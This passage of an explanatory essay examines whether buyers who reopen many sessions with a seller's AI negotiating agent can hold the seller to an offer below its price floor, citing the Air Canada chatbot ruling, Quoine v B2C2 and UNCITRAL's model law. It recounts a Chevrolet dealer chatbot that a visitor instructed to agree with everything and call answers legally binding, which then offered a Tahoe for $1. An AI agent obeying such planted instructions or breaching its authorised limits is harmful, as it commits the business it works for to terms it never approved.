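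The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada pointed to its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written term would have protected the airline.

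Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided Moffatt's case. A buyer who restarts should also worry about having to show reasonable reliance. Moffatt asked once and believed the answer. A buyer who has seen 99 offers above $900 and picks the one at $700 would find it much harder to claim they believed it was the seller's considered price.

A buyer who gets an offer through an obvious trick probably has an even weaker claim to it. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every answer legally binding. The chatbot then agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe, an expensive SUV, for $1. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and the exchange never led to a court ruling. Nobody could honestly think that $1 was the dealer's price. An offer of $700 for a $1,000 item is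 harder to dismiss, because shops often hold 30% sales.

The closest court case on what a buyer must know is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). After a software failure at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, the trading program of its customer B2C2 made sales at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed them. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) reports that the court held that the reversal breached Quoine's contract with B2C2 despite the software error.

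Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other side had made a mistake. Since programs had made the contracts, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the defence required that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of this. The court considered the period from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Lord Mance dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have set the trades aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen that something fundamental had gone wrong.

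B2C2 won because its programmer had not planned for the error. A buyer whose software rejects every authorised price and waits for $700 is in a weaker legal position, because the stopping rule is evidence that the buyer did plan for one. The same offer could therefore bind the seller to a customer who got it in one session but not to a buyer who opened a hundred to find it. This is only an extrapolation, because the Singapore court was dealing with deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way, unlike a seller's language model.

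The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has proposed a rule that covers both kinds of program, in a model law it adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). Article 7 of UNCITRAL's text attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

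A buyer who has opened 100 sessions would probably meet the second condition. The first could be a problem for a seller who tests its agent carefully. If the tests show a 1% breach rate and the seller deploys the agent anyway, the buyer can argue that the seller should have expected the $700 offer. Sellers should still test their agents and fix the problems they find.

The model law has force only where a country enacts it, and Article 8 is optional. Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle the question by contract instead. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

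None of these decisions concerns a price that a language model agreed to while bargaining. The BMW Toronto dispute of 2026 came close, but the dealer paid before a court ruled, and the Perplexity case is about access to a website. For now, neither a seller who wants to cancel a $700 sale nor a buyer who wants to keep it can count on winning.

### Whether restarting is fair

Some people will see nothing wrong with opening many sessions. Shoppers have always compared prices and come back another day hoping for a better one. The seller chose to bargain instead of posting a price, and chose an agent whose offers vary. That variation also benefits the seller whenever a customer accepts $990 without asking again, and few sellers refund the difference.

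In an interview with Kern for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026), CarEdge chief Shefska argues that agents help close the gap between dealerships, which bargain every day, and most people, who rarely buy a car. Shefska thinks a dealer who would give a human shopper a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from that shopper's agent. CarEdge sells such agents, so Shefska has a commercial interest in this argument. Shefska accepts that sellers may check whether an agent is authorised, and expects agents to identify themselves openly, unlike CarEdge's agents in 2025, which used anonymous addresses.

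The argument for a shopper's right to send an agent doesn't obviously justify sending the same agent to the same seller a hundred times under different names, which misleads the seller about how many people are interested.

Running many sessions also costs the seller money. If each session uses ten cents of computing, a buyer who opens 100 adds $10 to the seller's costs, whether or not the buyer makes a purchase. Amazon made a related complaint about Perplexity, that AI traffic forces it to filter out false advertising views before it bills advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. The appeals court was not persuaded by the harms Amazon described, but the case involved an agent that shopped for its users, not one that reopened the same negotiation.

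If one customer in ten opened 100 sessions with the agent in the running example, the seller would lose about $17 per sale on average. The seller would probably recover this by raising prices or ending bargaining altogether, so people who don't have an agent or don't like haggling might end up paying for other customers' discounts.

The objection is strongest when the buyer is hoping the agent will breach its price floor. A buyer who opens ten sessions and takes the best authorised offer pays a price the seller had agreed to accept from somebody. A buyer who refuses those offers and holds out for $700 is waiting for the agent to make a mistake at the seller's expense, like a customer who keeps returning to a cashier known to miscount change. Enforcing the floor in code prevents that mistake. The remaining dispute would mostly be about the cost of the extra sessions, and a seller could cover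 a ten-cent session with a very small fee.
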